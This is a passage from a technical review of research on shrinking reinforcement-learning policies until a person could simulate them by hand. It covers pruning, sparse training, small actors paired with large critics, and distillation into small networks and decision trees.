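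They then tested whether the final connections would work as a ticket by taking the mask from the end of a run, resetting the weights to their starting values and training again with the connections fixed. When the agents learned by trial and error, these tickets did clearly worse than networks whose connections kept changing. When the agents cloned an expert, the tickets did about as well as the full network, and only networks with fixed random connections did badly. The pattern was the same on all four robots.

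This agrees with the gap Vischer and colleagues found and makes its cause clearer. A very sparse actor with fixed connections can represent good behaviour, since cloning produces it, but reinforcement learning tends not to find it. The actor may not be the obstacle, because the agents trained by reinforcement learning also had to rely on a sparse critic, which cloning doesn't need.

### Sparse networks against small dense ones

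Pruning a wide network and training a narrow one both produce a policy with fewer weights. Graesser, Evci and colleagues (2022) ran the broadest comparison of the two in *The State of Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used three learning algorithms on 15 Atari games, five simulated robots and three simple control tasks, with at least 10 runs per experiment. For each level of sparsity, they also trained a dense network with narrower layers and about the same number of weights.

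The sparse networks did better in almost every case. On average, they could lose 80% to 90% of their weights with little loss of return. Gradual pruning, which removes weights over the course of a single training run, often gave the best results. Methods that moved connections around came next, and fixed random connections did poorly. But results varied widely between environments, and in Qbert no sparse method matched the full network at any level of sparsity.

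Graesser and colleagues found little difference between RigL and adding new connections at random. They suggest that the training signal is too noisy to show where a connection would help. Tan and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. With the learning algorithm in the table above, RigL was clearly ahead of random growth only on Hopper when the critic was trained in the usual way. With the improved training, it was ahead on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, and about equal on HalfCheetah.

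Dense networks may do worse than sparse ones of the same size partly because they have to connect every neuron to every input. On Ant, the small dense networks in the *RLx2* experiments reached 17% of the full return. That version of Ant has 111 inputs, and the sparse actor ended up with almost no connections to the last 84. A dense actor of the same size has about 26 neurons per layer, and more than half its weights connect to those 84 inputs. Removing the useless inputs first might therefore make small dense networks much more competitive, but neither study tried it.

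Spreading the same number of weights over more neurons also seems to help, as it did in Bebchuk and Shavit's logical task. Tan and colleagues trained sparse networks on Humanoid with 256 or 1,024 neurons per layer and a similar number of weights. With fixed random connections, the wider network had a return of 4,916, compared with 4,248 for the narrower one. This is weak evidence because returns varied widely between runs, and standing still gives a return of about 5,000.

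Graesser and colleagues also found that shrinking the actor's share of the weights to 10% rarely hurt performance, whereas shrinking the critic's share hurt it considerably. The actor, which is the policy a person would read, therefore tolerates a small size better than the critic.

### Sparsity and the ability to keep learning

More recent work suggests that sparsity can help for reasons unrelated to finding a good subnetwork. Large networks in reinforcement learning often lose *plasticity*, the ability to keep learning from new data. One symptom is a growing number of *dormant* neurons, whose output stays close to zero compared with that of others in the same layer.

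Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed connections at random before training and kept the same ones removed throughout. They tested this on some of the hardest simulated robots to control in common use, including a humanoid and a dog. Dense networks got worse as they grew beyond about 17 million weights, but sparse networks kept improving. In a network of about 109 million weights, removing more connections consistently helped, up to 90%, the highest level tested, and the sparse versions scored up to 40% higher than the dense one. But networks of the default size, about 4.5 million weights, did slightly better at low sparsity and much worse at high sparsity.

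The large dense critics developed many dormant neurons, and the gradients that update their weights shrank. The sparse ones largely avoided both problems. Ma and colleagues also tried resetting the weights during training, a known remedy for lost plasticity. This helped the large dense networks a lot but didn't help the large sparse ones, which is good evidence that the sparse networks hadn't lost much plasticity.

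These results don't fit a simple version of the lottery ticket hypothesis. If extra weights only supplied more candidate subnetworks, a larger dense network would never do worse. The connections were also random, so no selection took place. Random masks probably failed in the earlier studies because they left too few weights. Here, keeping 10% of 109 million weights leaves about 11 million, more than twice as many as the full default network has.

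*Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Todorov, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues, 2025) found similar benefits when one agent learned several tasks. On five grid-world tasks, a standard agent earned 0.65 of the maximum reward when dense, 0.81 with gradual pruning and 0.80 when its connections moved during training. Resetting weights to their starting values, as in the search for winning tickets, helped little.

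Resetting dormant neurons directly was also a remedy, giving a score of 0.83. Normalising each layer's outputs kept nearly all neurons active, but that agent scored only 0.33, so preventing dormancy was not enough. Network design also mattered. An agent with modules built to keep tasks from interfering scored 0.84 when dense and 0.85 with gradual pruning, but moving its connections reduced the score to 0.78.

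On ten robot-arm tasks, Todorov and colleagues pruned either the actor alone or both networks. The dense agent succeeded 73% of the time, the agent with both networks pruned 75%, and the agent with only its actor pruned 81%. Pruning can thus improve the actor, the part of the agent that people would want to read. Todorov and colleagues leave for future work whether pruning also makes the actor easier to interpret.

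Training a randomly chosen subset of weights can also be enough in language models. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve small pretrained models on mathematics and sorting problems. Training a random 1% of the weights worked about as well as training all of them, and nearly all of 20 random selections succeeded despite having almost no weights in common. But the other 99% of the weights kept their pretrained values and were still used in every calculation, so only the change to the model was sparse and the model was as large as before.

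### Why a sparse policy is still hard to simulate

Tan and colleagues trained a HalfCheetah actor with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, which would have about 72,000 weights if dense. With 90% of them removed, about 7,200 remained, and the actor earned 99.8% of the full return. For Walker2d, which has the same numbers of inputs and outputs, they removed 97% of the weights and kept 98% of the return. The table uses the earlier assumptions of ten seconds per weight and one mistake per thousand steps.

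| Policy | Weights and constants | Time for one action | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 256 neurons per layer | 71,942 | 200 hours | Effectively zero |
| The same, 90% sparse | About 7,200 | 20 hours | Less than 0.1% |
| The same, 97% sparse | About 2,200 | 6 hours | 12% |
| Dense, 32 neurons per layer | 1,830 | 5 hours | 16% |
| Linear | 108 | 18 minutes | 90% |

A tenfold reduction is valuable for a computer, but a person would still need two and a half working days to compute a single action, down from five working weeks. Pruning would have to remove about 99.85% of the weights to match the linear policy's arithmetic. Graesser and colleagues tested sparsity up to 99%, which would leave this actor with about 720 weights and a person with two hours of work per action. With the learning algorithm that gave their clearest results, average returns held steady up to about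 90% sparsity and then fell.

The time estimates for sparse networks are also too low, because the surviving connections follow no regular pattern. Every neuron in a dense layer uses every input in the same order, but in a sparse layer a person also has to look up which two neurons each weight connects, so 7,200 weights become about 21,600 numbers to read.

The individual neurons are not simple either. Tan and colleagues make the number of connections in each layer proportional to its inputs plus its outputs, so most of the pruning happens between the two hidden layers. At 90% sparsity, a neuron in the first hidden layer still combines about 8 inputs on average, and one in the second combines about 14. In the apartment experiments, a formula with eight weights was too long for people to use well. This actor's first hidden layer has 256 formulas of about that length, and their results feed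 into 256 longer ones in the second.

Sparse networks perform better than narrow dense ones for the same amount of arithmetic, at least at the sizes these studies tested. But pruning weights by size only deletes connections, and can't merge several neurons that do similar work or replace them with a shorter formula. The smallest lottery-ticket networks that Yu and colleagues trained for cart-pole had about 390 weights. A person would need more than an hour to do the arithmetic for each push by hand, while the hand-written rule for the same task needs three operations.

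## Training a small actor with a large critic

Nobody has to read or run the critic once training ends, so an engineer can make it as large as training requires and shrink only the actor. In the sparse networks that Graesser and colleagues trained, a small actor hurt performance less than a small critic did, which suggests that this approach can work.

Controllers for fusion experiments use this arrangement for speed. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained to operate the 19 magnetic coils of a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma. The control loop runs 10,000 times per second, so the actor is a fast network of four layers. The critic is much larger and has a memory, which helps it infer the state of the plasma from a series of measurements. *Reconstruction-free magnetic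 control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar design on another tokamak. Its critic received exact values from the simulator, while the actor received only noisy sensor readings.

An actor small enough for a fast control loop can be far too large for a person to simulate by hand. The actor that Subbotin and colleagues call compact has more than 38,000 parameters. At ten seconds per parameter, a person would need over 100 hours to work out one command, and the machine issues a new one every 250 microseconds.

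### How the actor and the critic affect each other

Most of the evidence on small actors comes from *soft actor-critic*, an algorithm that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) describe in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*. It trains the actor to earn a high return while acting as randomly as possible. The algorithm stores the agent's experience and trains on random samples from it. Each sample consists of a state $s$, the action $a$ that the agent took, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. Training adjusts the critic to reduce this loss:

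$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(Q(s,a) - \big[r + \gamma V(s')\big]\Big)^2$$

The square brackets contain the usual training target, and the loss is zero when the critic's estimate equals it. To calculate $V(s')$, the algorithm draws an action $a'$ from the current actor and looks up its value in two separately trained critics:

$$V(s') = \min\big(Q_1(s',a'),\, Q_2(s',a')\big) - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')$$

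Here $\pi(a' \mid s')$ is how likely the actor is to choose $a'$. The last term is larger for unlikely actions, so it works as a bonus for variety, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The actor has its own loss, in which $a$ is an action drawn from the current actor:

$$\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) - \min\big(Q_1(s,a),\, Q_2(s,a)\big)$$

Reducing this loss moves the actor toward actions with high estimates while preserving some randomness.

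The actor's loss contains no rewards, so the actor learns which actions are good only from the critics, and it will learn poorly if they are bad. A weak actor also harms the critics, because it collects the experience they learn from and supplies the action $a'$ in their targets. If the actor never reaches some part of the task, the critics have no data about it.

The algorithm takes the lower of two estimates because the actor moves toward high estimates, and some estimates are high only by mistake. Taking the minimum makes such mistakes less common, but it also steers the actor away from actions on which the critics disagree. Suppose the critics value one action at 50 and 40 and another at 44 and 43. The first action has the higher average, 45 to 43.5, but the second has the higher minimum, 43 to 40, so the actor prefers the second. The critics are likely to disagree most about actions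 the agent has rarely tried.

### A task that one neuron can solve

Mysore, El Mabsout and colleagues (2021), in *Honey, I Shrunk The Actor*, tested whether a small actor could learn if only the critic was large. They began with a task that has a known, tiny solution. The agent has a position $p$ on a line from −1 to 1 and has to follow a moving goal $g$. It observes only the difference, $o = g - p$. Its action $a$ is added to its position, and the reward is minus the remaining distance to the goal:

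$$r = -|g - (p + a)| = -|o - a|$$

The best action is $a = o$. If the goal is at 0.5 and the agent is at 0.2, it should move by 0.3. A single neuron with a weight of 1 represents this policy perfectly.

Mysore and colleagues tried five actor-critic algorithms in a popular code library that gives both networks the same size. None of them learned the task when the actor and the critic each had one neuron. Training became consistent only with two hidden layers of at least 8 neurons each, and was most stable with two layers of 16. When they kept the one-neuron actor but gave the critic two hidden layers of 16, the actor learned the task consistently.

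The formula for the reward helps explain this. With the ideal policy, later rewards don't depend on the current action, because the agent can always reach the next goal in one step. The critic therefore has to represent $-|o - a|$, which peaks where the action equals the observation. A critic with one neuron can only calculate a weighted sum, $w_1 o + w_2 a + b$, which has no peak. If $w_2$ is positive, a larger action always gets a higher estimate, so training pushes the actor to the right even when the goal is on the left. Two hidden ReLU neurons are enough to create the peak:

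$$-|o - a| = -\max(0,\, o - a) - \max(0,\, a - o)$$

The policy is thus simpler than the value function needed to train it. This explanation fits the three algorithms whose critics take the action as an input. In the other two, PPO and TRPO, the critic estimates only the value of the state, and the actor learns by comparing that estimate with what happened. A poor critic should slow their learning more than misdirect it, so their failure is harder to explain.

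The larger actors in this experiment were also worse in one respect. Mysore and colleagues plotted the actions of agents trained with one of the algorithms, and only the one-neuron actor with the large critic came close to the straight line $a = o$, while the larger actors followed the goal with needlessly complicated curves.

In the Game of Life experiments, small networks needed spare capacity to train reliably, and that capacity remained in the finished model. Here the spare capacity was in the critic, so the finished policy had only one neuron.

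### Shrinking actors on standard tasks

Mysore and colleagues then ran a benchmark on eight games and control tasks with up to four algorithms each. They allowed nine network sizes, from two hidden layers of one neuron each to layers of 400 and 300. For each combination of task and algorithm, they proceeded as follows:

1. Train with the usual network sizes on six random seeds, and use the results to set a target return.
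2. Search for the smallest size at which an actor and a critic of equal size come within 10% of the target.
3. Keep the critic at that size and search for the smallest actor that still comes within 10% of the target.

They report that the third step removed 77% of the actor's weights on average and up to 99%. The 23 results in their table average about 73%, including three cases where the search found no smaller actor. These percentages exclude the second step's reduction, which was often larger. For soft actor-critic on HalfCheetah, the second step cut the actor from 71,942 weights to 5,702, and the third cut it to 1,830, which is 68% fewer than after the second step and 97% fewer than at the start.

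The table shows five of the results, with the time a person would need at ten seconds per weight. TD3 is an algorithm similar to soft actor-critic.

| Task and algorithm | Weights in the usual actor | Weights in the smallest actor | Return, usual and smallest | Time for one action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, PPO | 4,803 | 15 | −75 and −72 | 2.5 minutes |
| Pendulum, soft actor-critic | 67,073 | 41 | −140 and −154 | 7 minutes |
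| Pong, PPO | 4,867 | 67 | 0.85 and 0.83 | 11 minutes |
| HalfCheetah, soft actor-critic | 71,942 | 1,830 | 11,555 and 9,619 | 5 hours |
| Ant, TD3 | 167,508 | 4,904 | 3,088 and 3,554 | 14 hours |

A person could realistically simulate the first three. The Acrobot actor has two hidden layers of one neuron each, so it condenses all six inputs into a single weighted sum and chooses among three actions on the basis of that number. It is almost a linear policy, and it performed at least as well as the usual network. (The Pong agent received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles instead of an image, which makes a small actor much more feasible.)

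The actors for the two robots still require far too much arithmetic for a person to simulate by hand. On Ant with soft actor-critic, the smallest working actor the search found has two layers of 64 neurons and 11,848 weights.

### What counts as comparable performance

Mysore and colleagues describe the small actors as performing comparably to larger ones, but their criterion allowed a large drop in return on HalfCheetah. The usual networks had a return of 11,555, but the target was only 10,000, with a 10% tolerance. Any return above 9,000 therefore counted as a success, even though that is 22% below the original performance. The final actor had a return of 9,619, a loss of 17%.

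Most of this loss came from shrinking both networks together, which reduced the return from 11,555 to 10,180. Shrinking the actor further reduced it to 9,619. This second drop is smaller than the variation between runs of the larger network, so it could be partly due to chance.

The procedure also never paired the smallest HalfCheetah actor with a full-size critic. By the third step, the critic had 64 neurons per layer instead of 256. A larger critic might have recovered some of the lost return, so the result doesn't show how well an actor with 1,830 weights can do.

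HalfCheetah with soft actor-critic is one of the less favourable cases. With DDPG, an older algorithm, the return on the same task rose from 7,026 to 8,274 as the networks shrank. On several other tasks, the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

### Why the critic needs more capacity

Mysore and colleagues suggest that the critic needs more capacity because it has to model how the task works and how that leads to reward, while the actor only has to adjust its actions to raise the critic's estimates. Their best evidence comes from Reacher, a task in which a robot arm has to touch a target. The error in the critic's estimates changed clearly with the critic's size but barely with the actor's.

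Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such a gap can be very large. They construct tasks in which the optimal action is easy to calculate but the optimal value is as hard to calculate as the output of an arbitrary logic circuit. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a network with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable width can represent the policy for these tasks but not the value function. They also construct tasks in which the optimal action and the optimal value are both hard to calculate. On four simulated robot tasks, they trained networks of equal size to copy a trained agent's policy and its value function, and the error was larger for the value function in every case.

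The two networks also seem to use different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) compared agents whose actor and critic shared most of their layers with agents whose networks were separate. In a set of video games, separating the networks removed 96% of the actor's information about which states follow one another and more than quadrupled the critic's. An actor that doesn't have to keep track of what happens next can presumably be smaller.

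Several recent studies of large networks also found that size matters more in the critic. *SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that enlarging the critic generally improved performance on hard simulated robot tasks, while enlarging the actor tended to reduce it. Its default critic is four times as wide as its actor. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) trained one agent on ten robot-arm tasks. Narrowing the actor's layers from 1,024 neurons to 200 did not noticeably hurt performance, but narrowing the critic's layers hurt it a lot. In *RN-D* (2026), wider actors learned faster but often ended up with similar returns. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) reports no large gain from enlarging an actor from 290,000 parameters to 2.7 million. The opposite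 arrangement can also work, as in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), which uses small critics to train large language models.

These studies show that very large actors are often unnecessary, but they are only weak evidence about actors small enough for a person to simulate. Even the narrowest actor that McLean and colleagues tried has more than 80,000 weights.

### Small actors that perform worse

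In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) kept the critics at full size and shrank only the actor. They used soft actor-critic on the DeepMind Control suite, a collection of simulated bodies that includes a hopper, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The usual actor has two hidden layers of 256 neurons each. They reduced each layer to 128, 32 or 8 neurons, which left about 32%, 5% or 1% of the weights, and trained each version with 10 random seeds. Performance fell in every environment they tested.

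The critics also got worse, although their size had not changed. Mastikhina and colleagues measured the critics' errors on the experience they had trained on and on experience from a separate agent with a full-size actor. The smaller the actor, the larger the second error was relative to the first. They interpret this as *overfitting*, meaning the critics fit their training data too closely to be accurate elsewhere. But a critic would also do badly on this test if its small actor had never reached the situations that a full-size actor reaches. The critics also had more dormant neurons, particularly in the environments where performance fell most.

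The smallest actors may have performed worse because they couldn't represent good behaviour, or because small actors collect worse experience. Mastikhina and colleagues tested the second explanation by making agents learn from each other's data.

Full-size actors were trained on exactly the experience that smaller actors had collected during their own training. The full-size actors did worse when the data came from a smaller actor. A full-size network can represent everything it needs for these tasks, so the data must have caused the worse performance.

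They also did the reverse, first training the smallest actor on a full-size actor's experience and then letting it collect its own. The smallest actor generally did better when it had more of the full-size actor's data, especially in environments where shrinking the actor had reduced performance most. Its size had not changed, so limited capacity can't explain all of its original shortfall.

Using the full-size actor's data for the whole training period sometimes made the results worse again. Mastikhina and colleagues suspect a known problem called the *tandem effect*, in which an agent learns poorly from another agent's experience even when that experience is good. This probably happens because an agent that never acts for itself can't discover when its estimates are wrong. The tandem effect could also have lowered the scores of the full-size actors that learned from smaller actors' data.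 But all of those actors learned passively, so passive learning alone doesn't explain why they did worse as the actor collecting the data got smaller.

When agents learned from images, exchanging data had no clear effect. These results varied widely between runs, and Mastikhina and colleagues saw at most a slight trend in the environments where small actors had lost the most.

### Pessimism and poor exploration

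Small actors chose less varied actions, and their critics gave lower value estimates. Mastikhina and colleagues conclude that the critics underestimated values and so discouraged exploration. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) had described how this can happen and called it *pessimistic underexploration*.

Suppose both critics underestimate every action except a mediocre one, so the minimum of their estimates peaks there. Training moves the actor to that peak and narrows the range of actions it tries. The agent then collects almost no experience of the better actions, so the critics keep underestimating them. The bonus for variety keeps the range of actions from shrinking to nothing, but it doesn't direct the agent toward the neglected ones. Overestimates cause less lasting trouble, because the agent tries the action, gets a worse result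 than predicted, and training corrects the critic.

The lower estimates are weaker evidence of underestimation than they seem. A critic is supposed to estimate the return of the *current* policy, and a small actor that performs badly has a lower return. Mastikhina and colleagues compared the estimates with those for a full-size actor, so part of the gap may reflect a real difference in return. Changing how the agent uses its critics is a better test of underestimation.

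They did this by replacing the minimum in both losses with the average or the maximum of the two critics. The formulas that Ciosek and colleagues use show how these options are related. If $\mu$ is the average of the two estimates and $\sigma$ is half the difference between them, then

$$\min = \mu - \sigma, \qquad \text{average} = \mu, \qquad \max = \mu + \sigma$$

The three options therefore differ only in whether disagreement between the critics counts against an action, makes no difference or counts in its favour. In the earlier example, using either the average or the maximum would have led to the action with estimates of 50 and 40.

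This simple change often improved the performance of small actors considerably. On a task where the hopper has to hop, a small actor trained this way did better than the full-size actor trained with the minimum. The gains were smaller when agents learned from images. The change also reduced signs of overfitting in the critics, as one would expect if the agents were collecting better experience.

The hopper result suggests that the minimum was limiting the full-size actor too. Optimism may therefore help both large and small actors on some tasks, rather than fixing a problem specific to small ones. It is still just as useful to someone who wants a small policy, but the result weakens the case that small actors perform badly because their critics are too pessimistic.

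Other attempts to repair the critics also suggest that raising their value estimates is not enough to improve performance. Mastikhina and colleagues tried five standard methods against overfitting, including normalising the critics' layers, penalising large weights and periodically resetting the output layer. Many of these raised the value estimates but did little for performance, apart from some gains on the humanoid walking task. Giving the critics access to the actor's internal calculations didn't help much either. Performance may depend on whether the actor tends to choose actions with uncertain value estimates.

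Ciosek and colleagues warn that this remedy, training the actor on the optimistic estimate, can cause severe overestimation. Their algorithm uses the optimistic estimate only to choose which actions to try during training, keeps those actions close to the current policy, and trains the actor and the critics on cautious estimates. Mastikhina and colleagues used the average or maximum everywhere and still got good results, but mostly with one algorithm on one collection of tasks.

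### How far the two studies conflict

Mysore and colleagues found that actors could usually be much smaller, while Mastikhina and colleagues found that smaller actors did worse. Much of this difference comes from how the two groups defined success. Mysore and colleagues counted the HalfCheetah actor that lost 17% of the original return as a success, but it would have been a clear decline by Mastikhina and colleagues' measure.

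The tasks and methods also differ. Mysore and colleagues included easy tasks such as Pendulum and looked for a suitable actor size for each task, so tasks that needed a large actor kept one. Mastikhina and colleagues reduced every actor to the same widths, including those for a humanoid. They also used default training settings, and acknowledge that small actors might do better with settings chosen for them.

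The studies' results are compatible where their setups are most similar. With soft actor-critic, a HalfCheetah actor with 32 neurons per layer did worse than the usual actor, and the Ant actor needed at least 64 per layer. Together, the results suggest that a tiny actor is enough for easy tasks, but that the usual training method lowers a small actor's return on harder ones.

Part of that loss comes from the experience a small actor collects, not from what it can represent. This would also fit the earlier finding that agents that clone an expert tolerate more pruning than agents that learn by trial and error, because the expert's data doesn't get worse when the agent shrinks. Mastikhina and colleagues' experiments don't show how much of the loss comes from experience. Some of the smallest actors may have been limited by their size even with better data or more optimistic critics.

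### How small the actor could become

The smallest actors in the DeepMind Control experiments are almost small enough for a patient person to work through by hand. For HalfCheetah, computing one action from a network with 8 neurons per layer takes about 45 minutes of arithmetic. Soft actor-critic also trains outputs that set how much the actions vary, but as Ciosek and colleagues note, the deployed policy typically uses only the average action, so a person can ignore the outputs for variation.

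Removing inputs would reduce the work further. Mastikhina and colleagues tried this by setting two-thirds of the actor's inputs to zero while the critics still received everything. Performance fell, but it fell less when they used the average of the two critics. They kept every third input without checking which ones mattered, so choosing inputs more carefully would probably hurt performance less.

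Distilling a large policy is another way to get a small one, but Mastikhina and colleagues argue that direct training makes it easier to build in safety constraints.

Neither study tried a purely linear actor on the robots. Training one for HalfCheetah with a large, less pessimistic critic would help show whether Mania and colleagues' policies had low returns because of random search or because of the linear formula itself.

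## Copying a large policy into a small one, and training small policies directly

Small actors often learn badly because they collect poor experience. Copying, or *distillation*, avoids this problem by having a large network explore and learn the task, so that a small model only has to reproduce its behaviour. Bastani and colleagues justify this with an idea from supervised learning, that large networks beat smaller models because they are easier to train, not because they can represent more. If the same is true of policies, a small model should do well when it is trained to copy a large one's actions.

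### Why the student has to act

A cloned policy's mistakes take it into states that are missing from the expert's record. For example, an expert that balances a pole well never lets it lean far, so a cloned policy that does has almost no examples of how to recover.

Suppose the student picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ at every step and, in the worst case, never recovers from a mistake. The expected number of correct steps before the first mistake, in an episode of $T$ steps, is

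$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (1-\varepsilon)^t$$

If any mistake ended a 500-step cart-pole episode, a student that chose the expert's action 99% of the time would last about 98 steps on average, and one that did so 99.9% of the time would last about 393. Real students do better because many mistakes are harmless, but high accuracy on the states the expert visits doesn't guarantee good performance.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, addressed this with a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

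1. Let the expert act, and record each state with the expert's action.
2. Fit the student to the record.
3. Let the student act. For each state it reaches, record the action the expert would have taken there.
4. Add these examples to the record, fit a new student to all of it, and go back to step 3.

Plain cloning stops after step 2. DAgger needs an expert that can supply an action for any state the student reaches, which is easy for a trained network but tedious for a person.

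DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. VIPER also uses the expert's estimates of future reward to work out how much a mistake would cost, and gives each state the weight

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

A state's weight is the expert's estimate of the return from that state minus its estimate of the return after the worst possible action. If the pole is about to fall, the estimate might be 400 after the right push and only 10 after the wrong one, so the state has a weight of 390. When the pole is upright, the estimates might be 450 and 449, for a weight of 1. VIPER then draws states from the record in proportion to their weights and fits an ordinary decision tree to the sample, so the tree's few tests are chosen mainly to fit the states where a wrong action loses the most reward.

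Bastani and colleagues showed that counting disagreements can be misleading by constructing a task in which one student disagrees with the expert in a tiny share of states and earns no reward, while another disagrees in a large share and earns almost the maximum. The trees produced by their method, VIPER, were about ten times smaller than DAgger's. But this advantage may disappear for trees small enough to read. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, found that VIPER and a version of DAgger performed about equally well at small sizes.

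### Forty thousand copies

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of copied policies in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They took trained networks from a public collection and copied them with cloning, DAgger and a version of DAgger that uses VIPER's weights. The students came in 15 classes:

- linear policies
- decision trees of five sizes, from 4 to 128 nodes
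- trees of the same five sizes whose tests use weighted sums
- networks of four sizes, from two layers of 2 neurons to two layers of 16

This produced about 40,000 policies, of which 35,000 were for classic control tasks such as cart-pole, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. The Atari students received the positions of objects instead of pixels.

To measure simulatability without human participants, Kohler and colleagues used the time a computer needs to choose one action as a stand-in for the work a person would do, and the size of the policy's file as a stand-in for how much there is to read. These correspond to the two senses of simulatability that Lipton separated. But standard software hides the differences, because it calculates whole layers at once, and policies of the same class got nearly the same scores however many parameters they had. Kohler and colleagues therefore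 rewrote every policy as plain Python that does one operation after another. Their linear policy for MountainCar becomes three sums, where $p$ is the car's position and $v$ its velocity:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{left} &= 0.969p - 30.830v + 0.575\\
\text{no push} &= -0.205p + 22.592v - 0.63\\
\text{right} &= -0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054
\end{aligned}$$

The policy takes the action with the highest score. At a position of −0.5 and a velocity of 0.02, the scores are about −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the car pushes right. At the same position with a velocity of −0.02, the scores are about 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. In both cases the car pushes in the direction it is already moving, much like the rule hidden in Shahnazari and colleagues' longer list.

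Kohler and colleagues checked these measures against the conclusions of earlier user studies. By run time, trees were easier than networks, as those studies had found. By file size, a network could be easier than a tree with a similar number of parameters, which fits Lipton's point about deep trees. These results are reasonable support for the measures, but a computer is a poor model of a person in some ways. Multiplying 30.830 by 0.02 takes a processor about as long as comparing two numbers, while a person finds the comparison much easier. Neither measure depends on whether the inputs mean anything to a reader.

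On the classic control tasks, the copies almost always matched their experts. On the robot tasks and Atari games, even the best copying method produced policies that did worse than their experts on average. Cloning was clearly worse than DAgger on the classic control and robot tasks, as expected given drift.

No type of policy was best in every environment. A tree gave the best combination of return and simulatability on Pong, and a small network did on LunarLander. Policies for LunarLander could become simpler up to a point without losing return, while only policies above a certain level of simplicity solved Pong. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity may help a policy generalise, although trees could simply suit Pong better than other types of policy.

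None of the copies solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 inputs, but fairly simple policies solved Pong (20 inputs) and HalfCheetah (17 inputs). Across tasks, the number of inputs was the best predictor of how long a good policy takes to run and how large it is. A readable policy for Seaquest may still be possible, because the copies were trained on at most 100,000 examples and even the largest were small. The threshold for solving HalfCheetah was a modest return of 3,000, while the usual network in Mysore and colleagues' experiments reached 11,555.

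### Copying can fail in tiny networks too

A small network can be hard to train even with an expert's answers. In *MAGNets*, Dey, Gangopadhyay and colleagues (2024) used DAgger to copy large networks into single networks of 4 to 16 neurons, and compared these with groups of equally tiny networks. To build a group, they added a small layer just before the expert's output and trained a separate tiny network to predict each neuron in that layer. The expert's final weights then turned the predictions into an action.

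| Task | Expert | One tiny network | Group of tiny networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 97 | 500 |
| MountainCar | −100 | −200 | −99 |
| LunarLander | 280 | 247 | 260 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,807 | −92 | 4,570 |
| Walker2d | 2,091 | 477 | 1,898 |

On cart-pole, the single network had four neurons, and two are enough to reproduce the rule $3\theta + \dot\theta > 0$ exactly. Its return of 97 was therefore due to a failure of training rather than a limit on what it could represent. Kohler and colleagues' copies did much better on such tasks, so different settings or more attempts might have fixed the training.

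The group has more weights, but it also gets better training data. Its networks learn from precise numbers instead of only the chosen action, and from states that the expert visited throughout its own training, including bad states it reached early on. The experiment doesn't show which difference matters most.

The cart-pole group has about 44 parameters, so a person could work out one push in about seven minutes. The HalfCheetah group has about 490, so one action would take 80 minutes.

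### Training the tree itself

A small policy trained to copy a large one is optimised for imitation, so it may not be the best policy of its size. In the slippery maze, for example, copying the optimal policy could not have produced the best tree of depth two. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees are not the best for their size either. They can also grow too deep for a person to simulate, as *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes.

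Training a tree directly is hard because its tests are all-or-nothing. A small change to a threshold usually changes no actions at all, so gradient training has nothing to follow. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues replaced each test with a smooth curve:

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\beta \cdot x - \phi)}}$$

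Here $\beta \cdot x$ is a weighted sum of all the inputs, $\phi$ is the threshold, and $\alpha$ sets how steep the curve is. A test might now send 70% of the decision down one branch and 30% down the other, and the tree's output is a weighted average of all its leaves. Gradient training can adjust every number in such a *soft* tree, but a person would have to calculate every branch to find the output.

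To make the tree readable, Silva and colleagues keep only the input with the largest weight in each test, restore the yes-or-no decision, and give each leaf a single action. This can lose what the tree learned. If a soft test had learned the cart-pole rule $3\theta + \dot\theta > 0$, the conversion would turn it into $\theta > 0$, which ignores how fast the pole is falling.

The return lost by making a soft tree readable depended heavily on the task. On cart-pole, the best soft tree earned 500 and its readable version 499.5. On LunarLander, the return fell from 97.9 to −88. A tree fitted to recorded actions did worse on both tasks, earning 66 and −281 respectively. That tree was trained by plain behavioral cloning, so DAgger or VIPER would have been a fairer comparison.

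Marton and colleagues avoid the conversion with their SYMPOL method. Their tree always acts using yes-or-no tests on single inputs, and training treats these tests as smooth only when computing how to adjust the tree's parameters. The critic remains a full-size neural network. Training such a tree is unstable because a change to the top test can send most states down a different route, so they collect more and more experience between updates as the policy improves.

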